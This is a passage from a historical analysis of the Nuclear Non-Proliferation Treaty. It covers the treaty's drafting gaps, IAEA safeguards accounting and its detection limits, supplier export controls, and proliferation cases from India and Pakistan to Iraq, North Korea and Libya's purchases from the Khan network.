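The largest was inspection. Non-nuclear-weapon states had promised to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated", but by 5 March 1970 nobody had negotiated one under the treaty. The delay was deliberate. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the talks, American and Soviet diplomats agreed in September 1967 that Article III could establish only general principles and that the exact terms would have to come from later talks with the IAEA.

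The negotiators also bargained over how long states could take to conclude safeguards agreements. Italy suggested five years and the United States three, while the Soviet delegation's instructions allowed one and a half. The final text gave states 180 days to start talks and 18 months to finish them, so a state could be a party for about two years before any inspection under the treaty began. It set no penalty for missing either deadline. The negotiators accepted this delay because Euratom's members would not have signed if the treaty had fixed the terms for them.

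The export rule in Article III had a similar gap, since it does not list the equipment it covers. West Germany's talking points of 1969 state, "in accordance with the American view", that each exporting country would decide for itself what the rule covered. That suited countries with nuclear industries, and it meant that a supplier that read the rule loosely could undercut one that read it strictly.

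Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline, while Article III, on inspections, sets deadlines in days and months. This too was necessary for agreement, since the two superpowers had rejected every proposal for specific measures. They could at least point to talks already under way. Nixon called the limitation of nuclear weapons "the next milestone" and said that talks with Moscow would resume in April, in remarks that the American ambassador to the UN circulated in *Letter Dated 12 March 1970 from the Permanent Representative* (Yost, 1970).

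The omission with the most awkward consequences is in Article II, which forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but does not say where manufacture begins. The treaty defines only one term, "nuclear-weapon State". Manufacture could begin with the finished bomb, the machined core, or the decision to enrich uranium beyond what any reactor needs. Foster told the Senate committee in July 1968 that a comprehensive definition was not possible then. In the American view, building a prototype or making parts useful only in a bomb would violate the treaty, but enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, so long as safeguards applied.

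Foster's answer shows that the lack of a strict definition was deliberate. Writing one was difficult partly because the same plants can serve civilian and military purposes, and intent is hard to define in advance. But a strict definition would also have met resistance from the industrial countries whose participation mattered most. In its talking points, West Germany insisted on freedom of research and claimed that non-nuclear states could carry out peaceful nuclear explosions if anyone found a way to tell the devices from weapons. A government that wanted that much freedom was unlikely to accept a ban on enrichment above a stated level.

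The treaty also has no penalty clause. If the IAEA finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council under its own Statute, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there. For a breach that does not involve safeguards, such as a nuclear power giving away a warhead, the treaty provides no procedure. The Baruch Plan had included automatic punishment, and the Soviet Union had refused to give up its veto over such punishment. By 1968 there was another reason to leave it out. Strauss already feared that the NPT would give Moscow a standing excuse to intervene in West Germany, and a clause authorizing action against violators would have confirmed that fear. Washington had also kept the word "punishment" out of its offer of help to victims of nuclear attack.

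The lack of a secretariat looks more like an oversight. The IAEA handles safeguards, but it answers to its own Board, and no permanent body oversees the rest of the treaty. The idea of having three depositary governments came from the 1963 test-ban treaty, where it let East Germany join through Moscow although Washington did not recognize the East German government. The governments that fought over amendments in 1967 and 1968 concentrated on other issues, perhaps because most of them saw the treaty as a set of promises that needed little administration.

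In practice, the depositaries handled the paperwork separately. The IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* notice records that Britain informed the agency on 5 March 1970 that the treaty had entered into force, the United States did so on 6 March, and the Soviet Union on 20 March. No office existed to call the members together before the next review conference if a party gave notice of withdrawal or accused another of cheating.

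## Inspections of declared material and the states outside the treaty, 1970–1990

The IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee in 1970 to write the inspection terms that the treaty had left open. In April 1971 the Board approved a model agreement, INFCIRC/153. A comprehensive safeguards agreement based on this model puts all the nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state under inspection. Finland's agreement was the first to take effect, in 1972, while Euratom's did not take effect until 1977.

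Under the IAEA's older agreements, inspectors watched particular reactors or shipments, usually because a foreign supplier had insisted on it. Under the new agreements, they followed nuclear material through the whole country, which is largely what West German and Japanese industry had asked for in 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and kept the older agreements, so they could run both inspected and uninspected plants.

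### From declaration to conclusion

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's corrected text of the model agreement, requires a government to set up a national accounting system and send the agency an initial report on all its nuclear material. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Mines and ore are exempt, and full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Inspectors check the initial report by visiting the places where it lists material.

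The government also describes the design of each plant, ideally well before any nuclear material arrives, and inspectors can visit to confirm the description. The agency uses the description to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where everything that enters or leaves can be measured, as can what is inside when necessary. A reprocessing plant typically has one area for receiving and dissolving used fuel, one for the chemical process and one for storing the product. A government can ask for a special area around a step that involves commercial secrets.

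Operators record every batch that moves between areas and keep the records for at least five years. The government reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month. Normally once a year, operators measure all the material in each area and compare the total with the records.

Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents and sealed it, they do not have to measure the contents again on their next visit if the seal is intact. Cameras cover places such as used-fuel pools, where removing something requires bulky equipment. The model agreement treats both as supplements to accounting.

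During routine inspections, the agency's staff compare the government's reports with the plant's records, test the instruments, and take measurements and samples of their own. They may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others, though some visits can be unannounced. The government can reject individual inspectors.

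The model also caps the amount of inspection. A reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plutonium plant, the annual cap in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of its inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant that handles 7,200 kg a year could therefore receive about 2,550 inspector-days, or seven inspectors a day. That cap is generous compared with the agency's actual inspections, which totaled only about 9,500 inspector-days worldwide in 1987.

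After each physical inventory, the agency tells the government how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. It also gives its Board a yearly report on safeguards as a whole. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it may report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board does not have to prove that the state is building a bomb, but before reporting the state it must give the government every reasonable chance to reassure the Board.

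Under the safeguards agreement, inspections stop while material is in submarine fuel or another non-explosive military use, which the treaty leaves uninspected. The agreement lapses if the state leaves the NPT.

The model agreement was weakest against secret plants, although it gave the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material, declared or not. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" if a government's information was inadequate, but it needed the government's consent to see additional places unless the Board declared the matter urgent. Before 1991, the agency never used this power to look for an undeclared plant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that a system focused on declared plants repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The case of Iraq led governments to strengthen the system with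 the Additional Protocol of 1997.

### How much plutonium could go missing

The objective of the inspections is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. INFCIRC/153 attaches no numbers to either phrase, so the IAEA adopted some during the 1970s. A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb. Detection is timely if the agency notices a loss before the state has had long to turn the material into a weapon. The goals, as given by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, are:

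| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The plutonium figure may be too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated the agency's research on safeguarding reprocessing, wrote in *Physics and Society* (1990) that a more efficient design might need only 2 or 3 kg.

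To find out whether anything is missing, the operator draws up a balance for each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 7,200 kg in used fuel and ships out 7,150 kg. Its books show that 350 kg should remain. If the operator measures only 310 kg, then 40 kg is unaccounted for, enough for five bombs.

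Plutonium can be missing from a plant's accounts without anybody having taken it, because some sticks to pipes or collects in waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. If the uncertainty is 1 per cent of the plant's throughput, which was the international standard for reprocessing plants in 1990, the standard deviation (the typical size of the error in the balance) is 72 kg. A plant that had lost nothing could easily show a shortfall of 40 kg.

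Inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they treat a shortfall as suspicious. Guidelines from the IAEA's outside advisers allow a false alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 118 kg. A real loss of 118 kg would raise the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. That makes 3.29 × 72 kg, or about 237 kg, which is 30 significant quantities.

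Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, published the best-known version of this calculation in 1990. According to Lyman, Miller put the figure at 246 kg for the Rokkasho plant that Japan was planning, which implies a throughput of nearly 7,500 kg. The small difference from the 7,200 kg example does not affect Miller's conclusion that accounting alone could not meet the agency's goal. In that example, a theft of 8 kg would have about a 6 per cent chance of raising the alarm, hardly more than the false alarm rate.

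The IAEA dealt with this partly by lowering its standard. It judged plants against an "accountancy verification goal" based on what the instruments could detect. Lovett put this goal at 250 kg for a large plant and thought better measurements could already reduce it to about 75 kg. By his account, the agency decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten the goal because doing so would penalize operators who measured well.

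Miller's number is for a plant of a size that did not yet exist in any non-nuclear-weapon state. Japan's Tokai plant, the largest reprocessing plant then under full safeguards, could handle 90 tonnes of used fuel a year, against Rokkasho's planned 800. By the same arithmetic, the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect at Tokai was about 27 kg, still enough for three bombs. The problem was therefore real before 1990, but much smaller than the Rokkasho figure suggests.

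### What cameras and weekly balances add

More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant between them, and because a steady theft shows up as a trend. Taking a full physical inventory each time is impractical. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, estimate that one takes about a week at a large plant, including cleaning out the equipment. Lovett favoured a method that leaves the plant running. Most of the plutonium at any moment is in storage tanks between stages of the process, so an operator can estimate the stock every few days from the volume and concentration of the liquid. He cited a study that found this method could detect losses of 18 kg over a week or 24 kg over a year, even with the 1 per cent error.

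In practice, frequent-balance accounting at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant fell far short of the goal of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month. The plant's operator described the system as fully operational in 2001. A pipe there later leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the first indication came eight months after the leak began. Accounting staff noticed the loss before the safety instruments detected it, and the plutonium never left the building.

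Cameras and seals can reveal a theft small enough to hide within the measurement error, because the thief still has to get the plutonium past them. They work well on storage pools and sealed product cans, but Kuperman and colleagues note that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and tanks to watch. Inspectors therefore also check the building against its design, preferably during construction, when they can still see where the pipes go.

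Enrichment plants present a different problem, because a plant that makes reactor fuel normally contains no weapons uranium, but its owner might rearrange the centrifuges to produce some. Between 1981 and 1983, the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia worked out an inspection scheme with the IAEA and Euratom. Inspectors would make 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls of a large plant, and the operator would have to admit them within two hours. That gave the operator time to cover up commercial secrets but not to remove evidence of illegal work. Seven years later, Britain and Japan were only beginning to use radiation detectors for these visits, and the Dutch and West German operators were still studying them.

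These measures made stealing from a declared plant risky, even though accounting could not reliably detect the theft of a single bomb's worth. A government planning a theft could not know how the measurement errors would fall or what a camera would record, and deterrence can work with less than 95 per cent certainty of detection. The agency was much weaker at deciding what to do about an ambiguous shortfall. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai that opened in 1988, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover what had stuck to it, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. By late 1996, the operator had spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment and had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg. As far as anyone knows, nobody had stolen the plutonium, but resolving the question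 took years when the goal was a month.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

None of this applied to the reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. In 1956 Canada agreed to help build the reactor, called CIRUS, near Bombay, and the United States supplied heavy water, which slows the neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a reaction. India promised both countries to use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and neither supplier arranged inspections. India built its own plant nearby to separate the plutonium.

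On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had not signed the NPT, so it broke no treaty obligation. Whether it broke its promises to Canada and the United States depended on the meaning of "peaceful". Both governments had warned India earlier in the decade that they did not consider any nuclear explosion a peaceful use. But the original contracts did not rule one out, and the NPT has an article on the peaceful benefits of nuclear explosions. These points supported India's legal argument. Its account of what it had tested was weaker, since Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

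Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States reacted more mildly and kept supplying fuel to a power station at Tarapur for several years. The test also drew attention to a danger that American officials had seen in 1968, that treaty members could legally stockpile bomb material. Their advice was "quietly filed away", according to the preface to *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004).

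### Export controls outside the treaty

The export rule in Article III still needed a list of the equipment it covered. A group of exporting states had been meeting in Vienna since 1971 to agree on one, under a Swiss official named Claude Zangger. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published the list in September 1974, four months after India's test. It became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The committee has no legal power, and each member applies the list through national law.

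The committee could not solve the whole problem, because France was a major exporter and belonged to neither the treaty nor the committee. In 1975 the United States therefore invited France, along with the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany, Canada and Japan, to private talks in London. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978. Buyers of items on its list had to:

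- promise not to use them for any nuclear explosion, including a "peaceful" one;
- protect the material against theft;
- accept safeguards on plants they built by copying certain imported technology;
- obtain the supplier's consent before re-exporting the most sensitive items.

Suppliers also agreed to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. This was the most important change in practice, since the treaty allows such sales under safeguards. In 1975 West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil both technologies. France had a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan but abandoned the project in 1978 under American pressure.

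The United States and Canada wanted to go further and refuse nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear material. France and West Germany would not agree. The United States adopted the rule for its own exports in 1978, but the NSG did not adopt it until 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq. Until then, a state outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor from an NSG member while running a weapons programme at uninspected sites, which the treaty forbade its non-nuclear-weapon members to do.

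Developing countries complained that a closed group of rich exporters was taking back what Article IV had promised them. Their objection to the procedure was reasonable, because buyers had no say in the rules. The United States answered that Article IV protects nuclear activities only if they conform with the ban on making weapons, and that it does not oblige any particular country to sell any particular plant. The text supports this reading, but it offers little help to a buyer that has kept its commitments and still cannot find a seller.

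### Israel, Pakistan and South Africa

Israel's nuclear weapons programme predated the treaty. France agreed in 1957 to supply a reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert and helped build an underground plant to separate plutonium. Norway sold Israel heavy water for the reactor in 1959 on Israel's promise of peaceful use. American scientists visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the separation plant. Most historians think Israel had assembled its first crude devices by the war of June 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature.

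In September 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding. No agreed record of the conversation is public, but historians have reconstructed the main terms from other papers. Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Outside estimates since then have mostly ranged from about 80 to 200 warheads.

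Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to seek a bomb in January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost a war with India and two years before India's test. With the French reprocessing plant in doubt, Pakistan turned to uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the European centrifuge industry, went home in late 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed for an enrichment plant at Kahuta as separate parts from European firms. The trigger lists covered complete centrifuges but missed many of their parts, so customs officials often had no legal grounds to stop the shipments. China, then outside both the treaty and the NSG, is widely reported to have supplied a bomb design.

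The United States had laws to punish such a programme but applied them unevenly. It cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the enrichment plant, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It stopped aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, when President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Pakistan first tested its weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India carried out a new series of tests.

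South Africa had its own uranium and developed its own method of enriching it, so export controls did less to limit its weapons programme. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and joint pressure from both countries and several European governments led South Africa to abandon the site. The programme continued without a test, and South Africa completed six bombs in the following decade.

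President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1989–1990, when the Cold War was winding down and Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not publicly admit until March 1993 that the bombs had existed. The IAEA then had to judge whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors reconstructed years of production from the operating records of the enrichment plant, which they had never inspected while it ran. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. South Africa helped them a great deal by providing records and access well beyond what its safeguards agreement required.

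The treaty did not bind these three governments, so they did not violate it by building bombs. France and China, the most important foreign helpers of Israel and Pakistan respectively, did not join until 1992.

### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that their countries would resume civil nuclear trade. The NSG's 1992 rule barred this trade because India would not allow inspection of its weapons plants. India offered instead to separate its civil and military plants and to place 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under permanent safeguards. The IAEA's Board approved an agreement for the civil plants in August 2008. It allows inspectors to examine "any items subject to this Agreement" (IAEA 2008), so they have no right to inspect anything India leaves out.

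The NSG works by consensus, and several members resisted an exemption, including Austria, New Zealand and Ireland, whose 1958 resolution had started the search for a treaty. They gave way on 6 September 2008, under heavy American pressure and after India had repeated its voluntary pledge not to test again.

Supporters argued that India would keep its weapons whatever the NSG did, that it had not passed its technology to others, and that more of its reactors would now be open to inspection. Opponents replied that India would get the trade that other countries had earned by giving up the bomb. They also pointed out that India was short of uranium at the time, so imported fuel for its power stations would free its own uranium for weapons.

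The exemption was consistent with the text of the NPT, which requires safeguards only on the exported items and the material they process, but it broke the stricter rule that the suppliers adopted in 1992 and the treaty's members endorsed in 1995. Opponents were right that this weakened the case for joining the treaty, although by 2008 few if any states were still deciding whether to join. The exemption did clearer damage to the suppliers' own rules. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China went ahead with two more reactors there, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the NSG in 2004 already covered them. When India applied to join the NSG in 2016, China blocked the application on the grounds that India had not signed the NPT.

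## Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria, 1991–2011

Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria secretly built or bought plants for making bomb material while belonging to the treaty, unlike India, Pakistan and Israel, which built their weapons outside it. IAEA inspectors caught only North Korea through their own measurements, with help from American satellite photographs. Iraq's programme came to light after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. British and American intelligence agencies uncovered Libya's, and Syria's reactor became public knowledge after Israel bombed it.

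### Iraq

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors. After Israel bombed one of the reactors in June 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret. Some of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. The first production plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

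Iraq relied mainly on calutrons to enrich uranium. These machines send electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few experts expected anyone to try them again. By 1991 Iraq had produced little more than a kilogram of lightly enriched uranium with them. It was also working on centrifuges, with help from German engineers, but was probably still some years from making enough material for a bomb.

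After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also ordered a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. Inspectors found all of the fuel in place in November 1990, and Iraq planned to extract the uranium before their next visit. Visits were six months apart, although the agency's goal was to detect any diversion within one to three months. American bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

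The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare and give up any weapons programme, and to let the IAEA inspect anywhere. Iraq at first denied having one. A defector told the Americans about Iraq's calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium. In late June, inspectors chased and photographed lorries carrying calutrons away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work on 7 July. On 18 July the IAEA's Board made its first finding of non-compliance, and the Security Council condemned Iraq in August.

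The agency destroyed the plants and had removed the last highly enriched uranium by early 1994. Iraq admitted the crash programme only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the minister in charge of it, fled to Jordan. Inspectors left in 1998, returned in 2002, and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived programme. The United States invaded that month, citing a revived programme as one of its reasons. The American search team later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. This supported the inspectors' finding, but they had used powers that no ordinary member of the treaty accepts.

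### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the Board confirmed in 1992 that the agency's existing agreements allowed special inspections to look for undeclared material, and it told governments to describe new plants as soon as they decided to build them. Other changes needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement.

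A comprehensive safeguards agreement mainly covers nuclear material. Under the Additional Protocol, a government must also declare activities that could support a secret programme even if no nuclear material is present. These include uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, research on the fuel cycle, and plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The government must also report trade in items on the trigger list, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

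The protocol lets inspectors visit more places, but it falls well short of a right to go anywhere at any time. Inspectors must usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working, and governments may hide commercial secrets from them. Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples at places the government has not declared. If the government cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, for example by giving them access to a neighbouring site.

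Environmental sampling has made it much harder to enrich uranium in secret. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single specks of dust. Enrichment plants nearly always release a few particles, and a speck with a higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium has came from such a plant or from somewhere that handled its product. The particles are hard to clean up completely, but they can also arrive on second-hand equipment, so a positive result usually needs further investigation.

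At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47, including Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia, had only the comprehensive agreement. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the protocol the general standard because it is voluntary, while South Africa wants every state to adopt it.

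Baker finds no known major failure in countries where the two instruments apply together. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments with something to hide can decline the protocol and nobody can count undetected programmes.

### North Korea's plutonium, 1992–1994

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, although the treaty allows only 18 months. It then declared that it had reprocessed used fuel only once, in 1990, at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and had recovered about 90 grams of plutonium.

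Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium's composition did not match North Korea's account of the fuel's time in the reactor, and the plutonium and the waste could not both have come from a single round of reprocessing.

The report gives no measurements, but part of the method is well known. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up in a sample shows when reprocessing last took place. By most later accounts, the samples pointed to several rounds of reprocessing between 1989 and 1991.

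The agency could tell that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium it left out. In January 1993 agency officials told North Korea that they could not rule out an additional amount of "grams or kilograms". The reprocessing waste might have shown how much, because reprocessing more fuel leaves more waste. The officials asked to take samples at two sites at Yongbyon where they suspected the waste was stored. Agency staff had briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. American satellite photographs suggested that the building also had an underground level.

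North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a hostile third party. In a paper distributed by the United Nations (1995), it argued that opening the sites to inspectors would amount to disarming itself. The agency answered that military sites were not exempt, and it offered to discuss ways to protect secrets unrelated to nuclear material. The agency had the stronger legal case, since the agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use wherever it is. But North Korea's suspicion of the source had some basis, because the photographs came from a country with which it had never signed a peace treaty.

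On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked North Korea for a special inspection, the first the agency had sought against a government's wishes. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The agency said its safeguards agreement with the country would stay in force during the three-month notice period. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against, and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

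American diplomats persuaded North Korea to "suspend the effectuation" of its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear group writing at the time, Western governments thought North Korea was still a full member, while North Korea said it had left and was delaying the effect only to hold talks. North Korea let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but refused full inspections.

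In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor. It claimed that this was the original fuel from 1986, which would mean that it had not removed an earlier load and secretly reprocessed it. Inspectors could have tested the claim by measuring selected rods, but they needed to know where each rod had been in the reactor, and the unloading destroyed that evidence. In June the IAEA Board suspended all technical aid to North Korea except for medicine, and North Korea left the agency. The American government was considering air strikes on Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and defused the crisis.

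### The Agreed Framework, 1994–2002

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, a US-led consortium would arrange for two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons plutonium, and supply heavy fuel oil until the first was running. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon to verify the freeze.

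The deal postponed the question that had caused the crisis, because North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until just before the key parts of the first reactor arrived. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records 17 rounds of technical talks that made no progress on the main issues. The reactors were also late. The first was due in 2003, but workers did not pour its first concrete until August 2002.

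The deal rewarded a violator, as critics said, but it also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods under seal for eight years, and two much larger reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs, never went into operation. The deal did not stop North Korea from secretly buying centrifuges. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to having an enrichment programme. North Korea later denied the admission, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

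The consortium suspended the oil shipments from December 2002. North Korea announced the end of the freeze on 12 December, began cutting the IAEA's seals ten days later, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. It then reprocessed the stored fuel.

### Leaving the treaty while in breach

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993 before suspending it. The treaty does not mention suspending a notice, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state can revoke one before it takes effect. If the suspension counted as revoking the notice, North Korea had to give a full three months' notice again and could not leave before April 2003. North Korea did not change its mind by then, so this argument could delay its withdrawal only by about three months.

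Lawyers disagree about whether a state that has already broken the treaty can withdraw from it. Article X does not say that a departing state must be in compliance, and some lawyers conclude that the right to leave is close to absolute. Others reply that the clause is for emergencies and that a government acts in bad faith if it withdraws to escape the consequences of its own cheating. The Vienna Convention supports a more limited rule, under which a state can leave but remains responsible for what it did as a member. But the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as membership, so a state can end inspections by withdrawing, even if it is still answerable for old violations.

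No one with authority has settled whether North Korea is still a party. The IAEA's fact sheet says that the members, the three depositary governments and the Security Council had issued no agreed statement, and that the agency itself could not decide. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chairman avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate in his custody. The usual figure of 191 parties still includes North Korea. In September 2025, North Korean diplomats in Vienna described their country as a nuclear-weapon state "which exists outside the NPT", according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The European Union's *EU Statement* says that North Korea can never have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, which is correct because the treaty reserves that status for states that had tested a nuclear device before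 1967.

When the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, the Council responded weakly, expressing "concern" in April. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The sanctions resolution also ordered North Korea to comply with the treaty's obligations, which made the dispute over its membership matter less.

In 2009 the Security Council promised to take up any future notice of withdrawal without delay, affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for earlier violations, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back their nuclear exports. But it did not require suppliers to do so, nor did it forbid a state in breach of the treaty from withdrawing.

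### North Korea's arsenal

The talks continued after the test. Inspectors returned in July 2007 and confirmed that five plants had shut down. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove the seals from the reprocessing plant. The inspectors left the country for good in April 2009. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017.

Frieß, Kütt and colleagues estimate in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025* that North Korea had about 40 kg of separated plutonium and perhaps 330 to 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium at the beginning of 2025. If the uranium is about 90 per cent enriched, this is enough for 17 to 72 weapons, based on the IAEA's approximate amounts for a single bomb. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the uranium, because a centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than a reactor. Other outside estimates in 2025 put the number of assembled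 warheads at about 50.

North Korea's capacity to enrich uranium is growing. In August 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with state media photographs of a visit by the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. It said the building could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. In November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the exterior of an extension to the older plant was also complete, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports. The agency cannot measure the plants' output from satellite images.

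### Libya and the Khan network

Libya joined the treaty in 1975 and began a secret centrifuge programme in the 1990s. Its main supplier was the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. He had built a network of companies and middlemen to buy parts for Pakistan's programme, and from the 1980s he also used it to sell. Iran and North Korea were also customers. Iraq received an offer in 1990 but did not accept it.

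The network sold Libya a nearly complete weapons programme. From 1997 it supplied centrifuges and parts, then took an order for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced design. It also provided drawings of a Chinese bomb. B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, coordinated much of the trade. A factory in Malaysia made precision parts, Swiss and German engineers helped, and a workshop in South Africa built piping for the planned centrifuge plant. Malaysia and Dubai were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because the companies dealt in separate parts, several could claim not to know what they were making.

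American and British intelligence agencies had been following the network for years. Libyan envoys approached the British in March 2003 and offered to discuss unconventional weapons. In October the two governments had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government announced on 19 December that it would give up its weapons programmes. The IAEA learned of the nuclear programme only that month.

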